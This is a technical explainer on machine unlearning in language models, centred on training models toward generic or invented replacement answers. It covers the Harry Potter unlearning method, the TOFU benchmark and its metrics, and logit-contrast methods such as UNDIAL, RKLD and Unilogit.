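# Unlearning by replacement: training a language model to give generic or alternative answers in place of what it knew

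## Background: why give a model another answer to learn

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of some of the training data from a model after training. The demand comes from privacy law, which lets people ask for the deletion of their data, from copyright disputes, and from developers who find that a model can recite something it shouldn't. Developers can't delete a text from a language model as they would delete a record from a database, because what the model learned from that text is spread over billions of numerical weights and mixed with what it learned from every other text. Researchers therefore train the model a little more, in a way meant to undo the text's effect.

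The obvious way to make a model forget something is to train it away from its old answer. Unlearning by replacement trains it toward a new one, either the answer that a model unfamiliar with the material might give or a plausible invention. The best-known example is *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), in which two Microsoft researchers tried to make Meta's Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. The reason for training toward a new answer lies in how a language model produces answers.

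### Predicting the next token

A large language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). To generate text, a program picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Chatbots produce their replies this way. Given the words "Harry Potter studies", the Llama 2 model that Eldan and Russinovich started from gave "magic" a probability of 0.22, "at" 0.17 and "the" 0.09.

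Underneath the probabilities are logits, raw scores that can take any value. If token *i* has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Because the probabilities have to add up to one, lowering one token's probability raises the probability of others. This constraint causes considerable trouble later.

During training, the model predicts each token of real text from the tokens before it. The loss for a token is $-\log p$, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero for a perfect prediction and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the weights in small steps that reduce it. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen body of text. For example, developers can turn a raw text predictor into an assistant by fine-tuning it on instructions paired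 with suitable responses. Most unlearning methods are also fine-tuning, but with an unusual loss or unusual text.

### What would count as forgetting

The strictest definition of unlearning compares the model with one that never saw the material. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, divide the training data into a precisely specified forget set and a retain set, which contains everything else. A retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because training involves chance, each run gives slightly different weights, so the definition compares probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution as retraining would. It is approximate if the two distributions are within some tolerance of each other, on a measure that may compare the weights or only the behavior.

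A developer can achieve exact unlearning by retraining the model without the unwanted data. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) also lists a second approach, which is to train separate models on separate shards of the data from the outset and combine them. Both take a lot of computation, and *FIT to Forget* (2026) calls exact methods prohibitively expensive for modern language models. In the Harry Potter case, pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while the approximate unlearning run took about one. But approximate methods come without a formal guarantee, so confidence in the result depends on how well it is tested.

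Under this definition, an unlearned model should still answer questions about the forget set, because a retrained model would guess, and sometimes the guess would be partly right. Yoon and colleagues point out that a blanket refusal can therefore look like perfect forgetting on a measure of overlap with the true answer, while resembling the retrained model less than a fluent wrong answer would. They also criticize replacement, classifying the Harry Potter method as knowledge editing because, in their view, it overwrites behavior without removing the influence of the forget set. This is partly a dispute about terminology, but it also raises the factual question of whether the model still has the old knowledge after it learns the new answer.

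### Push down, refuse or replace

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning using 200 invented authors. One of them is Takashi Nakamura, whose father is a mechanic and whose mother is a florist. Suppose a model has learned his parents' jobs and now has to forget them.

One option is to lower the probability of the answer. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) did so by negating the usual training objective, so that training lowers the probability of the text instead of raising it. This is commonly called gradient ascent. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler method derived from it, makes smaller changes as the answer becomes unlikely compared with its probability in the original model. Another option is to train the model to refuse, by pairing the same question with "I do not know the answer" or one of the hundred variants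 that Maini and colleagues wrote. Replacement trains the model on a sentence that gives Nakamura's parents a different pair of jobs.

*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) sorts these options by the feedback each gives. Pure suppression gives only negative feedback on the forget set, so the model gets no guidance on what to say instead. Refusal gives positive feedback, but a stock phrase that ignores the question is so unlike the model's normal answers that the weights have to change a lot to produce it. A false but ordinary sentence about Nakamura's parents is much closer to a normal answer. Some losses combine the options by making the new answer more likely and the old one less likely in the same step.

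### The case against reversing the loss

Eldan and Russinovich give two arguments against simply negating the loss, each based on a single sentence. In one, Harry Potter says to somebody "Hello. My name is", and the next word is "Harry". The model predicts this word easily, but hardly any of that success comes from having read the novels, because the start of the sentence already names him. Penalizing "Harry" here teaches the model that people do not give their own name after "my name is". Most tokens in a novel can likewise be predicted from grammar and context, so reversing the loss over the whole text mainly damages the model's general ability to use language.

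Later work supports the worry about collateral damage. In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) warn that updates across a whole response can suppress function words, and they confine their own forgetting loss to the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to a small Llama model and asked about Nakamura's parents, and the model replied with the word "always" repeated many times. Such output does not prove the "my name is" mechanism in particular, since gradient ascent also has a simpler fault. The reversed loss has no lower bound, so it provides no stopping point for training.

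The other sentence is "Harry Potter's two best friends are". Llama 2 gave almost all of its probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Suppose "Ron" comes next in the book and the reversed loss lowers its probability. That probability falls slowly at first, because the gradient on a token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, which is tiny when $p$ is close to 1. Once it has fallen far enough, the model's top prediction becomes "Hermione".

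Zhai and colleagues put this into algebra. If training drives the target's probability $p_t$ to zero and leaves the other logits where they were relative to one another, the runner-up's probability rises from $p_s$ to

$$p_s' = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

With made-up probabilities of 0.60 for "Ron" and 0.39 for "Hermione", the model ends up giving "Hermione" a probability of 0.975, which makes it much more confident in a fact from the books. If anything, the formula understates this effect. If the logits are free to move, a step of gradient ascent raises each of the other logits in proportion to its token's current probability, so the runner-up also gains on the remaining tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect.

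Li and colleagues looked for this in practice. They sampled many responses from a model before unlearning, sorted them into bands by likelihood, and tracked each band during unlearning. Gradient ascent and NPO both began by raising the likeliest band, which was also the closest in meaning to the answers being suppressed. Gradient ascent then broke the model completely, while under NPO the probability stayed on the paraphrases. For example, NPO lowered the probability of the sentence saying that one invented author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience" from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then answered "She mainly writes in English."

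This argument is strong against naive reversal but weaker against suppression in general. Li and colleagues penalize the model's most likely alternatives along with the target, and Zhai and colleagues flatten the leading logits together so that no runner-up can take over. Neither method needs a replacement answer. Eldan and Russinovich also concede that the reversed loss had worked in some privacy settings, perhaps because a string such as a phone number has no related alternative, like "Hermione", to take its place. But even when suppression works, it doesn't specify what the model should predict instead, and a retrained model would not produce a flat spread over the top candidates. Eldan and Russinovich wanted a token that fits the sentence and doesn't depend on knowledge of the novels. They called it the generic prediction, and estimated it partly by swapping the names in the books for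 ordinary ones.

### TOFU and its measures

Nobody has a copy of Llama 2 trained without Harry Potter, so nobody can check that estimate against one. TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids this problem by starting with invented knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the three most used benchmarks in the field, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still describes it as one of the most widely used.

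Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs for each of the 200 authors, 4,000 in all. They fixed attributes such as birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' jobs in advance, because in a trial run without them, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and their books were full of "echoes" and "whispers". They then fine-tuned existing models on the pairs, which raised Llama-2-7B's score for overlap with the correct answers from 0.36 to 0.98.

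The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors (the 1%, 5% and 10% splits), who are covered by 40, 200 and 400 questions respectively. Making the retrained model takes little compute, because the original pretrained model only has to be fine-tuned on the remaining authors. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) argues that this can stand in for training from scratch, since the invented authors appear nowhere in the pretraining data.

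The basic measurement is the truth ratio, which compares how likely the model finds wrong answers and a right one. For the question of which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, the right answer is historical fiction. GPT-4 supplies a paraphrase of that answer, plus five false versions in the same format, one of which makes her genre romance. Then

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average probability of the false answers}}{\text{probability of the paraphrased true answer}}$$

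with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A ratio well below 1 means that the model favors the truth, and a ratio around 1 means that it has no preference. The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. Newer papers often change the formula (*UnlearningSoup* uses a variant from OpenUnlearning), so truth ratios from different papers may not be comparable.

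Forget Quality measures how closely the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set match those of the retrained model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap *D* between the cumulative distributions of the two models' ratios and converts it into a p-value. By convention, a model passes if the value is above 0.05, meaning that the test finds no significant difference between the two distributions. In the original experiments, none of the four baseline methods passed on the 1% split, and on the larger splits the models with high Forget Quality had become unusable. Passing results have since become common. On the 5% split with Llama-2-7B, Zhai and colleagues report 0.63 for NPO and 0.71 for their own method, but only about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ for plain gradient ascent.

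This number is not comparable across splits, because it depends on the size of the forget set as well as the gap. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates it as $2\exp(-nD^2)$, where *n* is the number of questions in the forget set and *D* is the gap. A gap of 0.15 gives about 0.81 on the 1% split, a comfortable pass, and about 0.0002 on the 10% split, a clear failure.

A rising Forget Quality value doesn't always mean partial forgetting, either. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient ascent on the 1% split. The base-10 logarithm of Forget Quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model went on reciting original answers word for word. The model still failed the test, since −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001.

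Model Utility measures how well the model retains what it should keep. It uses three sets of questions at increasing distance from the forget set, covering the retained invented authors, real authors (100 questions) and general facts about the world (117). Each set is scored on the probability of the correct answer, the ROUGE score (how much of the reference answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's answer) and a rescaled truth ratio. Model Utility is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting scores, so a single very low score reduces it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 give 0.30, whereas their ordinary average is 0.72.

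None of the nine numbers behind Model Utility comes from the forget set, and Forget Quality is computed only from the probabilities of sentences written in advance. A model can therefore do well on both and still produce nonsense when asked about a forgotten author. Mekala and colleagues found this with NPO on the 10% split. Its Forget Quality was 0.68 and its Model Utility was intact, but its answers about the forgotten authors scored only 0.20 out of 1 when GPT-4o mini judged whether they were sensible and fitted the question. The retrained model, which had never seen those authors, scored 1.0.

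## What a model that never saw the material would say

The retrained model in that comparison gave sensible answers about people who were absent from its training data, so it must have guessed or invented them. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) asked a retrained model what the parents of the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa do. It replied that her father was a renowned makeup artist and her mother a research scientist. In the TOFU data, her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. An unlearned model that gave the same wrong answer would meet the retraining standard. Replacement methods are meant to predict such answers, usually without a retrained model for reference.

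### The retain-only posterior

Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, write the ideal as a probability distribution. Let *D* be the training data, $D_f$ the forget set, *q* a prompt and *y* a possible answer. The retain-only posterior is

$$p_R(y \mid q) = p(y \mid q,\; D \setminus D_f)$$

which is the retrained model's probability for that answer. The unlearned model should have the same distribution over answers.

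The ideal is therefore a range of answers. "Makeup artist" is one of many jobs the retrained model could have named for the father, and a second training run might well have produced "dentist" instead.

The definition also applies to prompts that have no obvious connection with the forget set. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on worked mathematics solutions without permission and then has to remove their influence. If the solutions improved the model's general mathematical ability, a retrained model would lack that improvement, and the unlearned model should lack it too. Training the model to give new answers to the same problems would not remove the improvement.

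### Four targets used in its place

Since $p_R$ is almost never available, methods train toward what Cong and colleagues call a surrogate target. They point out that a refusal or a uniform distribution matches $p_R$ exactly only in special cases. The same reasoning applies to the two targets that replacement methods use, a generic continuation and a specific made-up answer.

| Target | What the model learns to do | When this matches the retrained model |
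|---|---|---|
| Generic continuation | Continue as it would if the name were an ordinary one | The retained data contain nothing about the name, and the name itself gives no clue |
| One invented answer | Give that answer almost every time | The retrained model would settle on the same invention |
| "I don't know" | Refuse | The retrained model would refuse too |
| Uniform distribution | Give every candidate the same probability | Neither the question nor the retained data favor any candidate |

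Training on a single invented answer rarely makes a model respond as if it had never seen the material. It pushes the probability of that answer toward 1, whereas a model trained without any material about Hsiao Yun-Hwa should spread its probability over many jobs. Training on many answers sampled from that second model would reproduce the right spread, but one sentence written by GPT-4 is not such a sample.

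Whether a refusal matches what a model that never saw the material would say depends on the rest of that model's training. A model that has learned elsewhere to admit ignorance about people it doesn't know would still do so if retrained without the material. TOFU's retrained models mostly don't. On the 1% split with Llama-2-7B, Cong and colleagues found that the retrained model's answers had a 37.6% ROUGE overlap with the true ones, compared with 4.1% for a model trained to prefer "I don't know". This may be partly because every question in TOFU's fine-tuning data has a confident answer. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that false answers may come from the fine-tuning rather than the unlearning.

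A uniform distribution is the target furthest from ordinary language. Zhai and colleagues describe its full form, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, but use a local version that takes less computation. But after "her father works as a", even a model with no information about the family would give occupations a higher probability than most other words. A uniform target might suit the last digit of an unknown phone number, where the ten candidates are about equally likely. Yuan and colleagues recommend a uniform target because, they argue, nobody can predict what an ideal retrained model would output, while maximum uncertainty is well defined for any forget set.

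### The price of suppressing too much

Suppression specifies less than any of these targets. The developer picks a set of answers *A* and trains the model until their combined probability is at most a small number α. If *A* is too narrow, the model can still give paraphrases, as it did under NPO. If *A* is too broad, it includes answers the retrained model would also have given. Cong and colleagues call this the suppression-scope dilemma, and they prove a lower bound on the damage from the second error.

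Let ρ be the probability that the retrained model gives to the answers in *A*, and let π be the unlearned model's distribution. If π gives *A* a probability of at most α, and α is smaller than ρ, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_R, \pi) \ge \rho - \alpha$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_R \,\|\, \pi) \ge \rho \ln\frac{\rho}{\alpha} + (1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\alpha}$$

Total variation (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to any one set of answers. The gap for the set *A* is at least ρ − α, so TV is at least that large. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how strongly, on average, an answer drawn from the retrained model indicates that it did not come from the unlearned one. Sorting answers into two bins, inside *A* and outside it, cannot increase this divergence, and the right-hand side is the smallest value that the two bins allow.

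Suppose that a model has read fan sites but not the Harry Potter novels, and gives a probability of 0.30 to the right answer about some minor character. A developer suppresses that answer until its probability is at most 0.05. The total variation is then at least 0.25. Someone who knew both distributions, and saw one answer from a model picked by a coin toss, could name the right model at least 62.5% of the time. The KL bound is

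$$0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.05} + 0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.95} \approx 0.54 - 0.21 \approx 0.32 \text{ nats}$$

If the developer reduces the probability to zero, the KL divergence becomes infinite, because the retrained model sometimes gives an answer that the unlearned model never gives.

The bound also applies to refusals, since training a model to refuse suppresses every other answer. If the retrained model would refuse 2% of the time and the unlearned model refuses 95% of the time, the total variation distance between them is at least 0.93. Training the model to give a single invented answer that the retrained model would rarely produce leads to a similarly large distance. But when the retrained model would almost never give the suppressed answers, ρ is close to zero and the bound barely limits how closely the unlearned model can match it.

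### A book that other texts describe

Famous books have a large ρ because many other texts discuss them. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for this situation, separates knowledge that appears only in the deleted document, which the model should lose, from knowledge that other documents share, which it should keep. A model unlearning the Harry Potter novels should lose the wording of a chapter but keep the name of the school, which other texts also mention.

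MUSE-Books is a benchmark that uses the Harry Potter novels as its forget set and a fan wiki as its retain set. Cong and colleagues report that the original model scored 99.7 out of 100 for reproducing passages and 47.1 for answering questions about the novels. A model retrained without the novels scored 14.5 and 30.3. Leaving them out eliminated most of the reproduction score but only about a third of the question-answering score. Both scores measure word overlap, so what remained may partly reflect shared phrasing rather than knowledge.

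Their own method, which corrects the model's predictions with two small assistant models, scored 6.0 on the questions. They count this as the best usable result, since lower scores count as better on MUSE. But by their own definition it overshoots, because the retrained model would have answered many more of the questions correctly.

Eldan and Russinovich faced the same ambiguity. Their stated aim was to mimic retraining without the books, but their generic predictions imitate a model with no knowledge of Harry Potter. For "Harry Potter studies" they wanted continuations such as "art" or "the sciences", whereas a model trained on Wikipedia but not the novels would still be likely to predict "magic". Their forget set also extended beyond the 2.1 million tokens of the novels to include about a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and wiki-like entries.

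They admit that the method may remove more than the books, such as the Wikipedia article about them. They propose fine-tuning the model afterward on whatever related material it should have kept. They assume this would be easy but report no experiment on it. The extra fine-tuning could also undo some of the unlearning, since Yoon and colleagues cite evidence that a small amount of it can bring back supposedly forgotten information.

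How to read Eldan and Russinovich's results depends on whether Wikipedia would stay in a retrained model's training data. Their unlearned model named Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, which they recorded as a leak, though only of "wikipedia-level" knowledge. A model retrained on data that included Wikipedia would name Hogwarts too. The unlearned model also described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director". Although this looks like successful forgetting, a model trained on Wikipedia would be unlikely to say it.

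*The Erasure Illusion* (2025) separates the two aims. Data-level unlearning produces a model that never trained on the exact texts in the forget set. Knowledge-level unlearning removes everything a model could learn or derive from those texts, including what it could also have learned elsewhere. Retraining without the novels meets only the first aim. To meet the second, a developer would have to find and delete every other text that contains the same information before retraining.

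### Lucky guesses and invented lives

A model retrained without the material can also guess some answers correctly. For example, one of TOFU's invented authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never seen his name would probably guess that he was born in Kuwait. Training a model to say Peru instead hides the fact better, but makes it less like the retrained model. Any replacement answer that is deliberately false can have this effect.

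*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) measured how often answers leaked the target knowledge on TOFU's 10% split, using Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o compared each answer with the target knowledge, and a majority of five verdicts decided whether it leaked. On the direct questions, the original model leaked 98.25% of the time and the model retrained without the material leaked 23.75% of the time. On rewritten questions that left out the author's name, the figures were 15.60% and 3.60%.

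Some of the leaks behind the 23.75% may be generic guesses. For example, when asked about Elvin Mammadov, an invented author from Baku, the retrained model gave the answer that the city's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere inspired him. This is close to the true answer, but almost anyone would say it about a writer's home city. TOFU also makes guessing easier because GPT-4 invented all 200 authors and the retrained model was trained on 180 of them. Real biographies are probably less alike, and so harder to guess.

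The same study concludes that matching the retrained model is not a sufficient goal, and aims for as little leakage as possible. Its system, CURE, checks each draft answer against the forgotten material and rewrites it if it leaks. This cut the leakage rate on direct questions to 2.25%. If the leakage rates are treated as average probabilities, the bound implies that CURE's average total variation distance from the retrained model is at least 0.215. This difference counts as an error under the retraining standard, but it is the intended result if the goal is to keep the model from revealing the facts.

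Far more often, though, a retrained model makes up an answer. When Cong and colleagues asked theirs for a book by the fictional author Xin Lee Williams on the theme of "The Town That Drowned", it answered "The Drowned Cathedral", apparently adapting the title from the question. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check a TOFU retrained model's answers to the forget set, and it classified 74% of them as hallucinations. Even so, the answers had an average ROUGE overlap of 0.41 with the true ones, presumably because answers in TOFU repeat much of the question and follow stock patterns.

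### Is the retrained model the right goal?

The argument for imitating it can be set out in four premises:

1. A request to remove training data asks the developer to undo the effect of that data.
2. The effect of the data is the difference between the existing model and the one that would have existed without it.
3. Once that difference is gone, the model behaves like the retrained model.
4. Anything the retrained model says about the subject comes from data that the developer may go on using, so nobody has grounds to object to it.

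If these hold, the unlearned model should imitate the retrained one, inventions included.

The first premise holds for only some requests. A publisher that withdraws a license may only want its texts removed from the training data. Someone who wants an old address to disappear doesn't care which web page the model learned it from, so retraining without that page doesn't help them if the new model learns the address from another.

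The second premise is a problem in practice because the model without the data usually doesn't exist. Yuan and colleagues add that it is hard even to find everything about the target in a huge training corpus. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the retrained model can't serve as a direct reference for language models. Yoon and colleagues reply that a standard can be correct even if nobody can compute it, and that developers should state which approximation they use. The approximation could be a smaller model retrained without the data, or the last version saved before the data entered training.

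The fourth premise is the weakest. The model invented the claim that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father had a career in makeup, which appears in no document, permitted or otherwise. If he were a real person, the developer's right to use the remaining data would not make the claim harmless. Yuan and colleagues worry that such inventions could lead to litigation. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) proposes that a model should ideally acknowledge its limits consistently when asked about forgotten material. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* instead accepts false answers because the retrained model gives them too.

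Yoon and colleagues concede that a retrained model can both fabricate and reveal information. They answer that unlearning is meant only to remove the influence of a particular dataset, and that a developer who also wants truthfulness or silence needs a separate policy under a separate name. This is persuasive as a point about definitions, but it shows only that imitating the retrained model is the right goal for removing a dataset's influence. Meeting that goal may still fall short of what the person making the request needs. The choice of goal matters especially for replacement, because resemblance to the retrained model is one of the main reasons to prefer a plausible invention to an honest "I don't know".

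## Generic targets from the contrast between two models

Retraining Llama 2 without the Harry Potter books would have taken too much compute, so Eldan and Russinovich trained it further on the books, which took far less, and called the result the reinforced model. They reasoned that the extra training would raise the scores of tokens that depend on the books, so moving the original model's scores the opposite way would approximate a model unfamiliar with the books.

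### The reinforced model and the formula

The extra training consisted of three passes over the forget set. Afterward, the model gave Harry Potter completions even when the prompt barely hinted at the books. It completed "His best friends were" with the names of Ron and Hermione, and "The scar on his" with "forehead". For a prompt such as "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw", the original model (the baseline) already ranks "Ron" and "Hermione" highest. The reinforced model ranks them highest too, but with larger logits. The formula for the generic prediction uses this difference:

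$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Each *v* is a list of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, at a single position in the text. The difference in parentheses is the amount by which the extra training raised or lowered each token's logit. The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the formula penalizes only tokens whose logits rose. The coefficient α sets the size of the penalty, and Eldan and Russinovich used 5. Whichever token has the highest score after the subtraction becomes the replacement target. Fine-tuning then trains the baseline model to predict that token after the original passage. (In the full recipe, the baseline logits in the formula come from a copy of the passage with the names swapped.)

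Suppose that the passage so far ends "On his way to find" and that only three tokens are in play. With made-up logits and α = 5, the calculation is:

| Token | Baseline | Reinforced | Rise after ReLU | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 6 | 7 | 1 | 6 − 5 × 1 = 1 |
| Hermione | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 5.5 − 5 × 1.3 = −1 |
| his | 3 | 2.8 | 0 | 3 − 5 × 0 = 3 |

The highest-scoring token is "his", which could begin "his friends" or "his coat". If these were the only three tokens, the probability of "his" would rise from 3% to 87%.

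Eldan and Russinovich first wrote the formula without the ReLU, then added it because the results seemed better. They reasoned that only the logits that increased carry useful information. Without the ReLU, the formula would also raise the score of every token whose logit fell, by five times the drop. In the example, "his" would get a score of 4, which does no harm. But if "purple" had a baseline logit of 0 and the extra training happened to lower it by 1, its score would be 5, and the replacement target would be "On his way to find purple".

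The ReLU also makes the result depend on the zero point of each model's logits, which is arbitrary because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the reinforced logits in the table were all lower by 2, that model would make the same predictions, but no difference would be positive and the formula would subtract nothing. *UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) avoids this problem with a similar clipped formula that compares log-probabilities, which have no arbitrary zero point.

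### Two ways the contrast goes wrong

Suriyakumar and colleagues also worked out when this kind of subtraction gives the right answer. Applied to the reinforced model, and leaving out the ReLU, their condition is

$$v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}} = m\,(v_{\text{baseline}} - v_{\text{retrained}})$$

for some positive number *m*, apart from a constant added to every logit. In other words, the extra training has to push each token in the same direction as the original exposure to the books did, and by the same fraction. Setting α = 1/*m* then recovers the retrained model exactly. A value of 5 would be correct if the extra training moved every logit one-fifth as far as the original exposure had. Eldan and Russinovich didn't need an exact match, because they used only the top-scoring token. But they describe two situations in which even that token comes out wrong.

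In one case, the extra training changes the order of two names that both come from the books. The baseline may favor "Ron", while the reinforced model, having learned the plot in more detail, favors "Hermione". With the same baseline logits as before, the reinforced logits might be 5.6 for "Ron", 6.8 for "Hermione" and 2.8 for "his". Only the logit for "Hermione" has risen, so only that name is penalized, and the scores become 6, −1 and 3. "Ron" stays on top, and its probability rises from 60% to 95%, much as "Hermione" gained from the reversed loss.

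The other failure occurs when the baseline model already gives one token almost all the probability. A generic token that trails "Ron" by *g* logits overtakes it only if reinforcement raises Ron's logit by more than *g*/α. In the first example the gap was 3, so the logit had to rise by more than 0.6. After a prompt full of names from the books, the gap might be 10, and the logit would have to rise by more than 2. But the gradient is tiny when Ron's probability is already close to 1, so further training has little effect. Eldan and Russinovich found that reinforcement seemed to make almost no difference in such cases. Raising α doesn't solve this, because it also increases the penalty on every token whose logit rose by accident.

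They tested the method without the swapped names, and it performed badly. The familiarity score, which measures how much a model's completions reveal knowledge of the books, started at 0.290, and the full recipe reduced it to 0.007. They write that with the contrast alone, the score "never dropped by more than a factor of 0.3", whatever settings they tried. Much of the familiarity remained, whether this means that the score lost at most 30% of its value, leaving about 0.20, or that it never fell below 30% of its value, which is about 0.09.

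The contrast was also "completely ineffective" on several basic prompts, such as "Harry Potter's best friends are". It worked better on "He had a scar on his forehead. His name was", making "Harry Potter" a much less likely completion. That prompt contains no name from the books, so the difference fits the explanation about near-certain predictions. The contrast was therefore weakest on the prompts that anyone checking for forgetting would try first.

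### Training the contrast into the weights

Eldan and Russinovich used the subtraction only to prepare training labels. The result was a single model with new weights that no longer needed the reinforced model. Several later methods kept this arrangement but built the target differently.

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, did without a second model. They treated the next token in the forget set as the one to forget and lowered its logit by a fixed amount γ:

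$$\text{logit}_{\text{adjusted}} = \text{logit}_{\text{original}} - \gamma\, e_{x_t}$$

Here $e_{x_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the token $x_t$ and a 0 for every other token. The adjusted logits give a teacher distribution that the model learns to match. This distribution stays fixed throughout training, so the loss has a minimum, unlike the loss in gradient ascent.

*UNDIAL* tested this on passages that the small GPT-Neo model had memorized, measuring how much of each passage the model could still reproduce. With γ = 3, this memorization score fell from 0.202 to 0.111, while MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human writing, fell only from 0.718 to 0.674. With γ = 10, the memorization score was 0.019 and MAUVE was 0.450, but perplexity, where lower values indicate more fluent text, rose from 17 to 66. NPO did much worse when pushed that far, with a MAUVE score of 0.026.

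The replacement target in *UNDIAL* often isn't generic. Dong and colleagues say that lowering the memorized token's logit encourages the model to produce the second most likely token. With γ = 10 and the baseline logits from the first example, the logit for "Ron" falls to −4 and "Hermione" gets 92% of the probability. Gradient ascent has the same runner-up problem, but *UNDIAL*'s fixed target at least prevents the collapse into nonsense.

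Wang, Zi and colleagues (2024), in *RKLD*, went back to the reinforced model and used Eldan and Russinovich's formula unchanged. But where the Harry Potter recipe kept only the top token, they trained the model on the whole teacher distribution, using the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)}$$

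where $\pi_\theta$ is the distribution of the model in training. This loss is large when the model gives a high probability to a token that the teacher makes unlikely, such as a penalized name. It puts less pressure on the model to copy the teacher's own favorites. Wang and colleagues wanted this because a token may top the teacher's list merely because the subtraction removed everything above it.

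*RKLD* reports that, of the methods it compared, only its own passed the Forget Quality test on TOFU's 10% split without using the retain set. Using the teacher's answers directly, without training a model on them, gave poor Forget Quality and Model Utility. The paper suggests that further training on material the model already knew may have taught it little that carried over to paraphrases, while the subtraction damaged other answers. The trained model may have avoided the second problem because it learned from the teacher only on the forget set. Its success suggests that a contrast between two models can provide useful training targets even when it is too crude to use directly.

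More recent work has questioned whether a target built once, from the original model, can be accurate. In *Unilogit*, Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025) compared *UNDIAL*'s targets with the predictions of a retrained model for MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles. On 100 samples from the forget set, the targets were never closer to the retrained model's predictions than the original model's outputs were. As γ approaches zero, the targets become those outputs.

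*Unilogit* instead lowers the memorized token's probability to 1/|V|, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and recalculates the target from the current model at every step. The logit that achieves this for token *k* is

$$\tilde h_k = \log\left(\frac{1}{|V|-1}\sum_{i \neq k} e^{h_i}\right)$$

where $h_i$ are the current logits. Vasilev and colleagues found that these targets moved closer to the retrained model during training and ended up closer than the original model's outputs. The other logits stay where they are, though, so "Hermione" would still inherit most of the probability taken from "Ron" in any single target. *DUET* (2026) gives up on the generic prediction and trains the model to match the highest logits of a teacher that produces refusals.

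### Subtracting while the model answers

A developer can also leave the original weights unchanged and correct the logits each time the model generates a token. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this contrastive decoding and classifies methods like *RKLD* separately, as knowledge distillation.

An early version came from Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They wanted to unlearn from a large model *M* whose weights the developer could not access. They took two identical copies of a smaller model, froze one ($M_o$) and trained the other ($M_o'$), and added the difference between them to the large model's logits:

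$$\ell = \ell_M + \alpha\,(\ell_{M_o'} - \ell_{M_o})$$

Before training, the difference is zero, so the system behaves exactly like the large model. Training adjusts $M_o'$ until the combined system no longer gives the unwanted answers. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the two small models' probabilities, raised to the power α.

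One of their examples shows how much the answer depends on α. They asked about the genre of Hina Ameen, an invented TOFU author who writes about geology. With α at 0.2 or 0.5, the system still said geology. At 1, the value used in training, it said "mythology", which was fluent but wrong. At 2, it produced gibberish. The training in this example used gradient ascent, which doesn't specify a replacement, so a plausible alternative appeared only in a narrow range of α between values that gave the original answer and values that gave gibberish.

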